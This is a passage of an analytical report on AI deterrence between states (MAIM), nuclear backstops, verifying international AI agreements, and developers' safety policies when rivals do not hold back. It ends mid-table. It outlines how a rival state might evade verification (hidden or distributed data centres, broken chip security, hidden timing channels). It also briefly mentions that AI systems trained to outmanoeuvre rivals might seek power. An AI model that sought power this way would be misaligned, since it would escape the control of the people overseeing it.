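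Deterrence also requires both sides to hold similar beliefs about AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state will slow down only if it expects an attack, and it will expect one only if it thinks its rivals regard advanced AI as very dangerous or decisive. A government that considers superintelligence a fantasy may keep going because it does not realise that anyone else is alarmed. They compare this to the danger in nuclear crises that there is always someone "who doesn't get the word".

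In her essay for the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of one another's abilities and intentions. A faster and more open race might therefore be more stable. Brundage disagrees, because speed encourages developers to cut corners. If Kreps is right, MAIM has a drawback, since it would keep states in that uncertain period for longer.

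### Stopping the project for long enough

MAIM is least dangerous if states can sabotage AI projects without missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that they will be able to do so for long. Governments will probably protect their most important AI projects much better than companies do today, and the projects could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix their own security weaknesses. Better surveillance could make it harder to get a saboteur inside. Even states with strong cyber forces have rarely used them to do severe, targeted damage during wars.

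If projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scenario in which one state starts hiding its most advanced work. Its rival wrongly concludes that the work is going on in a particular data centre and considers firing missiles at it, which could start a nuclear war. The same danger exists if only some states lose the ability to sabotage a project, because those states may see missiles as their only means of survival.

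Their argument dates from July 2025, and AI systems have since become much better at attacking networks, so attackers may keep up with the improved defences. But nobody outside the governments concerned can know whether they do, and MAIM is unstable if a state merely believes its rival's project is out of reach.

The effects of successful sabotage may also not last. Data centres are vulnerable because they are large and few, but developers also make progress through better algorithms and chips, which do not depend on any one site. If a project needs 100,000 chips today and this number halves every year, it will need only about 3,100 after five years, which are much easier to hide or to spread across several places. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that MAIM would probably slow AI development without permanently stopping it.

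Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think a delay could be valuable, because it could give researchers time to work on keeping AI under control and governments time to negotiate. But MAIM might also make AI systems more dangerous. Each state would want systems that could watch and outmanoeuvre its rivals, and training them to do this might encourage them to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure how much difference this would make, since states would train AI to favour their own interests anyway.

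### Controlling escalation

Barnett and Scher compared four scenarios for advanced AI. They rated the risk of war as high under both Threat of Sabotage and an American national project to build superintelligence first. They rated the risk of losing control of AI as medium under Threat of Sabotage and high under the national project. These ratings are their own judgements rather than results from a model, but they show why sabotage might appeal to people who fear losing control of AI more than war.

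Threats of retaliation in kind do not solve the problem if one side has much less to lose. Mueller, drawing on a commentary he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, compares this to a chess player who gladly gives up a rook to take the opponent's queen. Suppose the leader's AI industry is worth 80 to it and the laggard's is worth 20. If each destroys the other's, the laggard loses less and no longer has to fear being left behind. To deter the laggard, the leader has to threaten something other than the laggard's AI industry, which means widening the conflict.

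Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. In their view, capable states would probably threaten sabotage even if no one had designed a system for it, so the task is to stabilise those threats. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney, likewise treats the original argument as a forecast of what great powers will do.

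This is a good answer to anyone who rejects MAIM simply because sabotage is dangerous. If the danger exists anyway, clear limits and remote data centres can only help, unless they make states more willing to attack. It is less effective against critics who doubt that states would attack at all. If those critics are right, the threat is empty, and better communication will not make it credible.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence. An unrestricted race would also increase the risk of nuclear war, and they cannot say whether it would do so more than MAIM. They think the case for deterrence is strongest in an emergency, when there is good evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is close and states have few other ways to prevent it.

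### How likely a preventive attack is

None of these writers puts a percentage on the chance that a state would attack a rival's AI project. In October 2026, Rendall and two colleagues gave reasons on both sides but did not settle the question. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the 2026 paper is not an independent check on it.

They give three reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the project. And the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless, and cite Wildeford and Delaney and a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash.

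However, states have gone to war because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The danger of war is greater because Taiwan, which China claims, produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

The first reason for doubt may be weakening. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins. But a leader who believes that AI will decide economic and military competition may not expect a machine that could disarm every rival, and may compete hard without considering a preventive attack.

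Mueller finds it reassuring that deterrence usually works. Wars between states have been rare in the past 80 years despite plenty of hostility, and leaders tend to avoid risks they know are large. Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues argued in another article in July 2025 that AI probably will not cause the next big war. Mueller also points out that China might be happy to let the United States go first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. China would then have good reason to spy on American projects but little reason to destroy them.

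He worries most about a government that thinks it has no good alternative, as Japan's leaders did when they went to war with the United States in 1941. He also worries about small attacks, which look safe and are easy to deny but can grow into larger conflicts. The side that is ahead might also launch a preventive attack to protect its lead, so a restrained side that is behind could become a target.

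### What a restrained actor can threaten

An actor that has given up every offensive capability cannot take part in MAIM, because it can watch a rival's project but cannot sabotage it. It may benefit if another power deters the rival, but it then depends on that power's judgement about when to act.

Most proposals for restraint ask for less than this. A state might decline to build AI for cyberattacks but keep its existing armed forces. It could still threaten to strike a data centre, but it would lack the milder options, covert sabotage and cyberattacks, that come before missiles in MAIM. It would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war, and its rival might reasonably expect it to do nothing.

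A restrained state can also use sanctions against a rival. Brundage lists tariffs, limits on financial transactions, visa bans and full embargoes as penalties for states that break AI safety standards, and expects them to work best when several countries act together. But a rival that expects a decisive advantage may accept years of economic loss to get it.

### Nuclear forces as a backstop

A nuclear-armed state may not need to stop its rival's project if the rival could not conquer it afterwards. The political scientist James Fearon makes this case in his essay for the RAND collection, using North Korea as his example. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally.

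Fearon compares older great-power wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake. Kim Jong Un, for example, probably cares more about staying in power than anyone else cares about removing him.

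AI would undo this only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an opponent's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. For a first strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment, without ever having tested the operation. With an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 targets, it would have only about a 37% chance of destroying them all. Decoys would lower that chance further. Fearon also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the necessary sensor data may be impossible for any computer.

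An attacker would not need so many separate successes if a cyberattack disabled many weapons at once. To counter this, Fearon proposes isolating the control systems more strictly from outside networks. He also expects the effects of many cyberattacks to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered.

A perfect defence would be even harder to build. A threatened state could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver its weapons by some other route. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines into large lakes on their own territory.

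Rendall and colleagues are less confident. Some of the researchers they cite fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence work. They also quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who compare superintelligence to a god, and suggest that people trying to predict whether it could defeat a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas trying to predict how humans could defeat them. Fearon responds to such arguments that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy can protect against it, and he sets that possibility aside. Rendall and colleagues hold that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to imagine.

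Fearon's case is strong for AI that falls short of that extreme. His conclusions need not hold forever, because a threatened state only has to keep enough of its weapons safe at each stage. Doing so could be expensive and dangerous, since states might build more weapons or loosen their control over them to make sure they can retaliate. Fear of a first strike could also make leaders quicker to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, even if such a strike was impossible.

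Nuclear weapons benefit a restrained state most by limiting how much it can lose by falling behind in AI. They protect its territory and its government's survival, but do much less for its markets, its companies' secrets or distant territory that its rival cares about more. Mueller adds that some attacks are too small or ambiguous for a nuclear threat to be believable, though nobody knows exactly where that threshold lies. Nuclear weapons also cannot protect a country from a superintelligence that its rival has built and lost control of, a danger that MAIM was in large part meant to prevent.

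### Allies and resilience

A state without nuclear weapons can rely on an ally that has them, but this protection is limited because, in Fearon's auction, the ally will bid according to how much it cares. It may care enough to resist an invasion but not enough to risk nuclear war over damage to another country's data centre. The ally may also be racing to develop AI. In that case the restrained state avoids the offensive work but depends on a government that does it, and a rival may treat the two as a single opponent.

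Allies can also host some of each other's AI infrastructure, so that no single attack destroys too much. Mueller lists this as a measure for deterrence by denial, along with concealing and hardening sites, intercepting attacks, and preparing to rebuild quickly. Most of these measures threaten nobody, so a restrained state can adopt them without breaking its promise, but it has to pay for them before any attack happens.

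Resilience can discourage a rival from attacking the restrained state's projects, but it does not discourage the rival from racing ahead with its own, which is what MAIM is meant to prevent. It can also undermine MAIM, which works only while both sides' projects remain vulnerable. If a leading state makes its data centres very hard to sabotage, its rival may suspect that it is preparing to race. Mueller concludes that a state cannot maximise both the protection that deters attacks and the vulnerability that reassures rivals. This trade-off is milder for a state that is behind or has openly slowed down, because its rivals have less reason to want its projects to stay vulnerable.

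### Why a company cannot deter a rival in this way

A private AI company has no nuclear or conventional forces and no treaty allies, and it can't impose tariffs or expel diplomats. If it breaks into a competitor's network, it usually commits a crime, even if the competitor attacked first. The courts and police that protect it from domestic competitors are little help against a foreign intelligence service.

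The company therefore relies on its government for deterrence by punishment. American military power probably discourages large attacks on the country's data centres, whoever owns them. Deterrence is less certain for limited or deniable attacks, because the government has to decide whether one company's losses justify confronting another state. Companies may also resist paying for protection that mainly serves the nation. Mueller expects the private sector to object to costly resilience measures unless it is convinced they are necessary.

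Restraint may not keep a company from becoming a target. A foreign state that wants to slow American AI could attack chip factories, power lines or data centres that many developers share, so a cautious company could lose its computing power in an attack that its less cautious competitors provoked. Mueller's list of possible targets also includes individual researchers and investors.

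## Checking that a rival is holding back

A state cannot deter a rival's project, or trust a rival's promise, without knowing what the rival is doing. The hardest case for a restrained state is a rival that promises the same restraint and secretly breaks that promise, as happened on a large scale with biological weapons.

### The biological weapons case

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research. His advisers doubted that the weapons were much use in war. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States already had nuclear weapons, which were much harder to copy.

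In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and dozens of other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons. The convention did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own biological weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly made medicines and vaccines, to work alongside its military laboratories. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

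In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The American government suspected a weapons accident. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found that plausible. Outsiders could not settle the matter until 1992, when President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible and a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson reached the city. The team mapped where the victims had lived and worked, and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

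Defectors revealed the wider programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989, seventeen years after the signing. Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. American and British officials confronted the Soviet leadership with Pasechnik's account and visited several sites in 1991, but their hosts concealed what they could and never let them into the military laboratories.

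The lack of inspections also made American restraint less convincing. Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed for years that the American programme continued in secret. He changed his mind only in December 1991, after touring the disused American sites.

The United States stayed secure in the meantime largely because it had given up biological weapons but kept its other weapons. It could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and Nixon reportedly told a speechwriter that it would. Biological weapons also act slowly and unpredictably, so they were a poor way to disarm an opponent. American scientists kept working on vaccines and treatments, though they didn't know which germs Soviet laboratories had made resistant to antibiotics.

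Nobody can tell how much the nuclear threat mattered, because Soviet leaders might never have used their biological weapons anyway. AI could also be a harder case, because a secret AI project might strengthen its owner in every field and eventually threaten the nuclear deterrent itself. A secret stock of anthrax did not help the Soviet Union build better missiles or a stronger economy. A restrained state might not have seventeen years to discover a rival's secret AI project.

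### Two claims about AI

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping to agreed limits. For AI, a state has to check that its rival's known facilities do only what the agreement allows, and that the rival has no hidden facilities large enough to matter.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the claim that a rival is complying at its known facilities into three parts: the rival really did the work it declared, that work obeyed the rules, and the same chips did no other work. A rival that wants to cheat will choose whatever is easiest to hide. Suppose inspectors would catch a violation at a known site 90% of the time but find a hidden site only 30% of the time. The rival will build a hidden site, and spending more on inspections of known sites will not help.

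Verification relies on counting compute because AI chips are specialised and bulky, which makes them easier to track than AI's other inputs. Data and algorithms fit on a disk, and electricity has many other uses. Chip production is also concentrated. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

A limit on compute only indirectly limits the dangers that states fear. Inspectors might confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed size without learning whether the resulting model is dangerous. A rival could also train a permitted general-purpose model and then use it for attacks. This is a serious gap for a developer worried about cyberattacks, because running a few copies takes far less compute than training, and Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands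 of chips for months. They think that two of these methods, security features inside chips and taps on the network, might also catch small-scale use.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle check every claim by itself, so several together would provide backup.

Estimates of how long the layers would take to build are rough. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews would need relatively little preparation. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) warns that the vast majority of the methods it reviews would need years of research and development. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have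 to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked.

| Layer | What it observes | How a rival might evade it | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code and data that each chip handles | Break the chip's security, or plant a flaw in its design | Probably the longest, since it may require replacing millions of chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, servers or buildings | Encrypt the data, or send it by a route without a tap | Months for a simple demonstration, longer for taps between individual chips |
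| Analogue sensors | Power use, heat and other physical signs | Hide work within the margin of error, or declare false work | Probably a few years |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Use a small, loyal team | Short, since they need no new technology |
| Interviews | Contradictions in employees' answers | Rehearse the answers | Short, since they need no new technology |
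| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and computer networks | Counterintelligence | Already in use |

**Security features in chips** give the clearest view. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, which can sign a certificate listing the code and data that produced a model. With Confidential Computing, two parties can run an agreed test on encrypted data without seeing each other's secrets. Nvidia and other companies have built or announced versions of these features, but such features have a poor security record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

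**Network taps** are separate devices, so states can fit them to existing equipment. They would work best between individual chips, but manufacturers keep those connections secret and often package them with the chips. Taps between servers are easier to install but reveal less. Either kind would handle enough data to fill a one-terabyte drive within seconds, so the taps would have to keep random samples or analyse the data as it passed.

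*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping only the wires between a computing cluster and the outside world. The taps record a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An inspector can later demand the original data, compare it with the fingerprint and check it in a confidential facility. A gateway device blocks subtler ways of sending data, such as messages hidden in the timing of signals. The rival could still do secret work inside the cluster, but it would struggle to get the results out through the wires. Guards would have to stop anyone carrying them out on a disk.

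**Analogue sensors** cannot show directly what a chip is computing. Chips use anything from under 1% to about 90% of their capacity, depending on the task and how well engineers have set it up. Inspectors would therefore combine the sensors with "proof-of-learning", in which trusted chips repeat random parts of a declared training run and compare the results. They would then check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing estimated from the sensor readings. A rival might submit fake training code that copies in precomputed results. If inspectors can account for chip use only to within 10%, a rival could also hide the work of 10,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000.

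**Whistleblower programmes and interviews** rely on secrets being hard to keep among many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer's staff should regularly visit a building that the inspectors control. If all visits are the same length, the employer cannot tell who reported something. But the Soviet programme employed far more people and still kept most of its secrets until 1989. A government that can punish employees and their families may need only a modest number of loyal employees, and AI may reduce how many people a project needs.

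**National intelligence** can work without the rival's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. But these agencies may be unwilling to reveal how they know something, so other countries may not believe them.

The layers also protect one another. To defeat a chip's security, a rival might need engineers to find or design a flaw and managers to approve the change, and any of them could report it. A rival that built a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of doing so, and that company's staff could report it too.

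If three layers of verification each had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 87.5% of the time. But if any trick that defeated one layer also defeated the others, the chance would still be 50%. A government that controlled the chip designers, data centres and staff could prepare a single false account that covered every layer.

### Inspectors in place of new technology

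Scher and Thiergart emphasise that access can often replace technology that is not ready. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. They could start immediately if governments let them in.

Access also makes some simple technical limits possible. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a cluster into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could deliver text to users but could not handle the much larger updates needed to train a model across many groups. Inspectors would not have to see any code, and existing equipment would need only minor changes.

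AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that a broad set of simple checks would make unapproved training extremely difficult to hide. It compares such training to taking off in a plane without an air-traffic controller noticing. In the online discussion *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians*, one participant objects that classified sites would not be open to inspectors. Another replies that states could track chips to make sure these sites did not have enough of them. This is a reasonable answer for sites that would need new chips, but not for sites with chips that nobody was tracking when the agreement began.

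Governments may also be reluctant to request an inspection. AMC Insights (2026) notes that states have not used formal challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful patron. It proposes that unusual signs, such as a jump in power use, should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to accuse another. This would avoid the political obstacle that the Soviet veto created for biological weapons. The suspected state could still refuse to admit inspectors, but its refusal would at least be a warning.

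A private company has no more power to inspect a foreign competitor than to deter one, so here too it depends on its government.

### Hardware-enabled guarantees

A hardware-enabled guarantee runs the check on hardware next to the chip. In the best-known design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), each AI chip shares an enclosure with a secure processor. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. In one version, the enclosure destroys the chip if it detects tampering.

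According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), such a system could count the operations a chip performs, use hashes to confirm which data went into a training run, and show that certain work did not take place. To show that, the system must account for nearly all of the chip's time, because the forbidden work could have been done in any unexplained hours.

Some designs only report, while others also enforce the rules. An enforcing chip might slow down unless it regularly receives a licence confirming that its owner is obeying them. This could make a hidden data centre useless even if nobody found it. But a restrained developer would be in danger if a rival could switch off its chips. An agreement could require several parties to approve any shutdown. Baker and colleagues also describe a milder arrangement, in which each state licenses its own chips from a few known machines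 and the other side monitors those machines. The other side would see every licence but could not refuse one.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The stronger versions are still a long way off. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has built a prototype in which several parties jointly control the start of a training run. Designers of such a system would have to decide who the parties are, how to manage the keys and what happens when one party does not respond.

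### How large a hidden site must be

Large training runs are easier to police than small ones because they need so many chips. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, roughly the speed of an H100, and achieves 40% of that in practice. The time for a run is then

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 10^15 × 0.4).

The table applies this to a run of 10^26 FLOP. The last column assumes, for illustration, that each year better algorithms halve the compute needed for the same result.

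| Chips | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for an equally capable model three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | Under 4 days |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 36 days |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | About 1 year |

A site of 1,000 chips looks harmless at first, because a project that takes eight years will fall far behind. A site of 100,000 chips is a serious danger and could finish its work between two monthly inspections, but it is hard to hide. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the larger site needs 140 megawatts, while the smaller one needs only 1.4 megawatts.

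Nobody knows where all the frontier AI chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to the companies that owned them. The data centres it had located housed only 15% of the total. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips had no known owner, and 100,000 chips would be 0.5% of the world's supply. The paper adds that the search for hidden sites becomes intractable as inspectors have to find smaller sites.

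*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether anyone could build underwater data centres large enough to train the most advanced models. Baker and colleagues suggest that a rival trying to hide a data centre might prefer to build it underground or disguise it as another kind of facility, though either would probably cost more than an ordinary data centre and involve more people who could reveal the site.

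Better algorithms would gradually undo the effects of sabotage, and they also make small sites more dangerous every year. In the example, a rival with 1,000 chips could finish in less than four years instead of eight if it did nothing for two and a half years and then used the improved algorithms. To keep the same capability out of reach, an agreement would have to halve its compute limit every year, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites. States could also restrict research on algorithms, but a few researchers with laptops are much harder to watch than a data centre.

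Distributed training, which spreads one run over many locations, also makes a large run harder to detect. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would together have as many chips as the largest site in the table. Even if slow connections between them halved their efficiency, they would finish the run in 58 days. Each site would use about 7 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which would not include sites this small.

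Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for buildings. A state that knows where every chip went can notice 100,000 missing chips whether they are in one place or twenty. It also needs to find out what happened to the chips sold before tracking began.

Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to make sure that states understand the newest AI systems, and use them to prepare defences, before others can build the same systems secretly. They do not think it can hold back a given capability forever. On this view, verification gives a restrained developer time, but the developer still has to use that time to prepare defences.

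### Secrets and targets

Inspections can also harm the state that accepts them. An inspector who sees enough to detect a violation may also see how a rival could copy a model or attack the building that houses it. Political scientists call this the transparency-security trade-off.

An agreement is possible only if

access needed to detect cheating ≤ access each side can safely allow.

A count of chips may be safe to share but reveal too little about how a developer uses them. An inspector given a full copy of a model would learn much more but could also steal it. If no level of access satisfies both sides, they may prefer to race even though both would like an enforceable agreement.

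The superpowers faced this problem when they negotiated a nuclear test ban. Earthquake monitors could not reliably distinguish small underground explosions from natural tremors, and the Soviet Union feared that on-site inspectors would spy. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, though they disagreed about other matters too. That summer the two countries and Britain agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which they could monitor from outside, but did not ban underground tests. An AI agreement could similarly start with the largest data centres, but like the test ban it would push forbidden work towards places that are harder to observe.

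The trade-off is worse for a restrained developer than for a well-armed one. A list of the developer's data centres would also show an attacker what to target. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union nonetheless told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that deterrence and physical protection can reduce the danger. But a developer that has given up retaliation must rely on physical protection alone or on an ally. It also has more to lose from theft if it is ahead, because a stolen model would give its rival capabilities that the agreement was supposed to stop the rival from building.

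*The Manhattan Trap* is more optimistic, arguing that verification has worked best when a forbidden project is separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian activity. It expects a superintelligence project to meet both conditions. This seems right for a giant project in dedicated buildings, but is less convincing for a commercial data centre, which can serve customers one week and train a model the next on the same chips. Biological weapons posed a similar problem, since a vaccine factory can have much the same equipment as one that makes germs for war.

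Technology could reduce the access that inspectors need. In a "trusted cluster", the inspecting side supplies and runs the computers in an inner room, while the inspected side controls the outer room. The inspected side blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave and lets out only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail". This way, the inspectors can trust the test and the developer can keep its model secret. Monitoring devices need similar precautions, because a sensor might contain a hidden transmitter or a means of sabotage. Both sides could agree on a simple public design and take apart a random sample of devices.

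Cryptography might one day remove the need to trust anyone's hardware. Harack argues in *AI Verification* (2026) that new verification tools could make rules credible without exposing state or company secrets. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, shows that a computation followed the rules without revealing the data. But *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies the amount of computation such proofs require as the main obstacle. Methods that need less computation provide only statistical evidence, and faster ones require trust in the chipmaker.

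### What states could use in late 2026

If governments agreed to admit inspectors, they could already count chips, install cameras, interview staff and protect whistleblowers. Even without an agreement, they could use satellite images, company records and their own intelligence. The UK AI Security Institute has also piloted limited confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that works on private computing, using the security features of current chips. This is useful between parties that broadly trust each other, but the chips' security features are probably not strong enough to resist a hostile government.

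Most devices that would let rivals check each other without such trust are still only designs. Cankaya and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that a demonstration of their network gateway would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway would still have to withstand skilled attackers before manufacturers mass-produced it.

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that combines network taps with an isolated audit facility, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that people working on such systems have mostly agreed on a similar first version. A developer would declare its work, and inspectors would check the declaration with devices fitted outside the chips.

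*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* suggests checking inference first, the everyday running of a finished model, and relying on later audits of models until methods for checking training are ready. If inspectors could confirm that a data centre was doing only inference, they would know it was not training anything new.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out how strict such checks would have to be. Its author would be confident that they substantially slowed training if they met at least one of three conditions:

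- Inspectors account for more than 95% of the computation. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, the remaining 5% would take about 19 months to perform 10^26 FLOP.
- The system wipes the chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase the gradual changes that training makes to a model.
- Inspectors recompute enough of the outputs to leave less than 0.01% of the channel's capacity for hidden messages, so that chips could not secretly exchange the results of training.

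The author knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodo works on verification technology, so it has a commercial interest in the request. It argues that such tools could let the United States and China pace AI development without naively trusting each other. Inspections and interviews could start as soon as governments agreed to them, but the technical tools still have to be built and tested against people trying to break them.

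## What developers did when rivals did not hold back

AI companies have had to decide how far to hold back without a reliable way to check what their competitors were doing. Several published policies that call for stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. Anthropic was the first to publish such a framework, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. California, New York and the European Union drew on these frameworks when regulating advanced AI.

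The hardest choice in writing such a policy is whether to follow it when a competitor has none or ignores its own. Anthropic changed its answer between 2023 and 2026.

### The promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could build them faster than it could meet the safety requirements for the next level.

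Anthropic planned to test each model for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing. The tests would give a warning before the model became dangerous. If the protections for the next level were not ready when the warning came, Anthropic would stop training. The company also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

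Anthropic did not treat a competitor's recklessness as an excuse. It assessed the danger of its models as if other companies' advanced AI did not exist, so that a rival's dangerous model would not make its own seem acceptable. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency in which a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The exception did not cover ordinary commercial rivals, and even in such an emergency Anthropic would consult governments and explain itself publicly as far as possible.

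The pledge tied Anthropic's hands only weakly. The company's board could amend the policy after consulting an outside trust, so the main penalty for dropping the pledge was damage to Anthropic's reputation.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

In May 2025, Anthropic still promised to pause training if its security was not ready, and in the worst case to delete a model. But by then it had added a footnote saying it might lower its own requirements if an ordinary rival passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it would admit how large the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. This reversed its 2023 position at least nine months before the better-known change of February 2026.

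OpenAI had made a similar provision in April 2025, when it wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its reason, given in the full *Preparedness Framework*, was that such a release could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the release had happened and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

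Critics objected to this provision, as Fortune (2025) reported. Its conditions make it stricter than the short version suggests, but they still give the developer with the weakest safeguards a lot of influence. Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI required an 8, and a rival released a dangerous system with a 3. OpenAI could then lower its requirement to just above 3 if it thought the overall risk would stay about the same. Any other developer with the same rule could do likewise. The rule would prevent the slide to zero safety that Armstrong and colleagues found for evenly matched teams, but safeguards might still end up close to zero.

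Small contributions to risk also add up. If five developers weaken their safeguards and each adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, each can call its own share small, but together they have added about five points.

How well a rival's lack of restraint excuses a developer's own depends on the type of risk. If criminals can already get help with an attack from a rival's public model, refusing the same requests elsewhere protects few people and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. The excuse is much weaker for the danger that a developer loses control of its own system, because each uncontrolled system adds a separate risk.

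### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, treated careless rivals as a central problem. It separated what Anthropic planned to do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in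 PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

Anthropic left some of its promises to delay in place but made them depend on what it knows about its rivals. The last row of the table follows from the others.

| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
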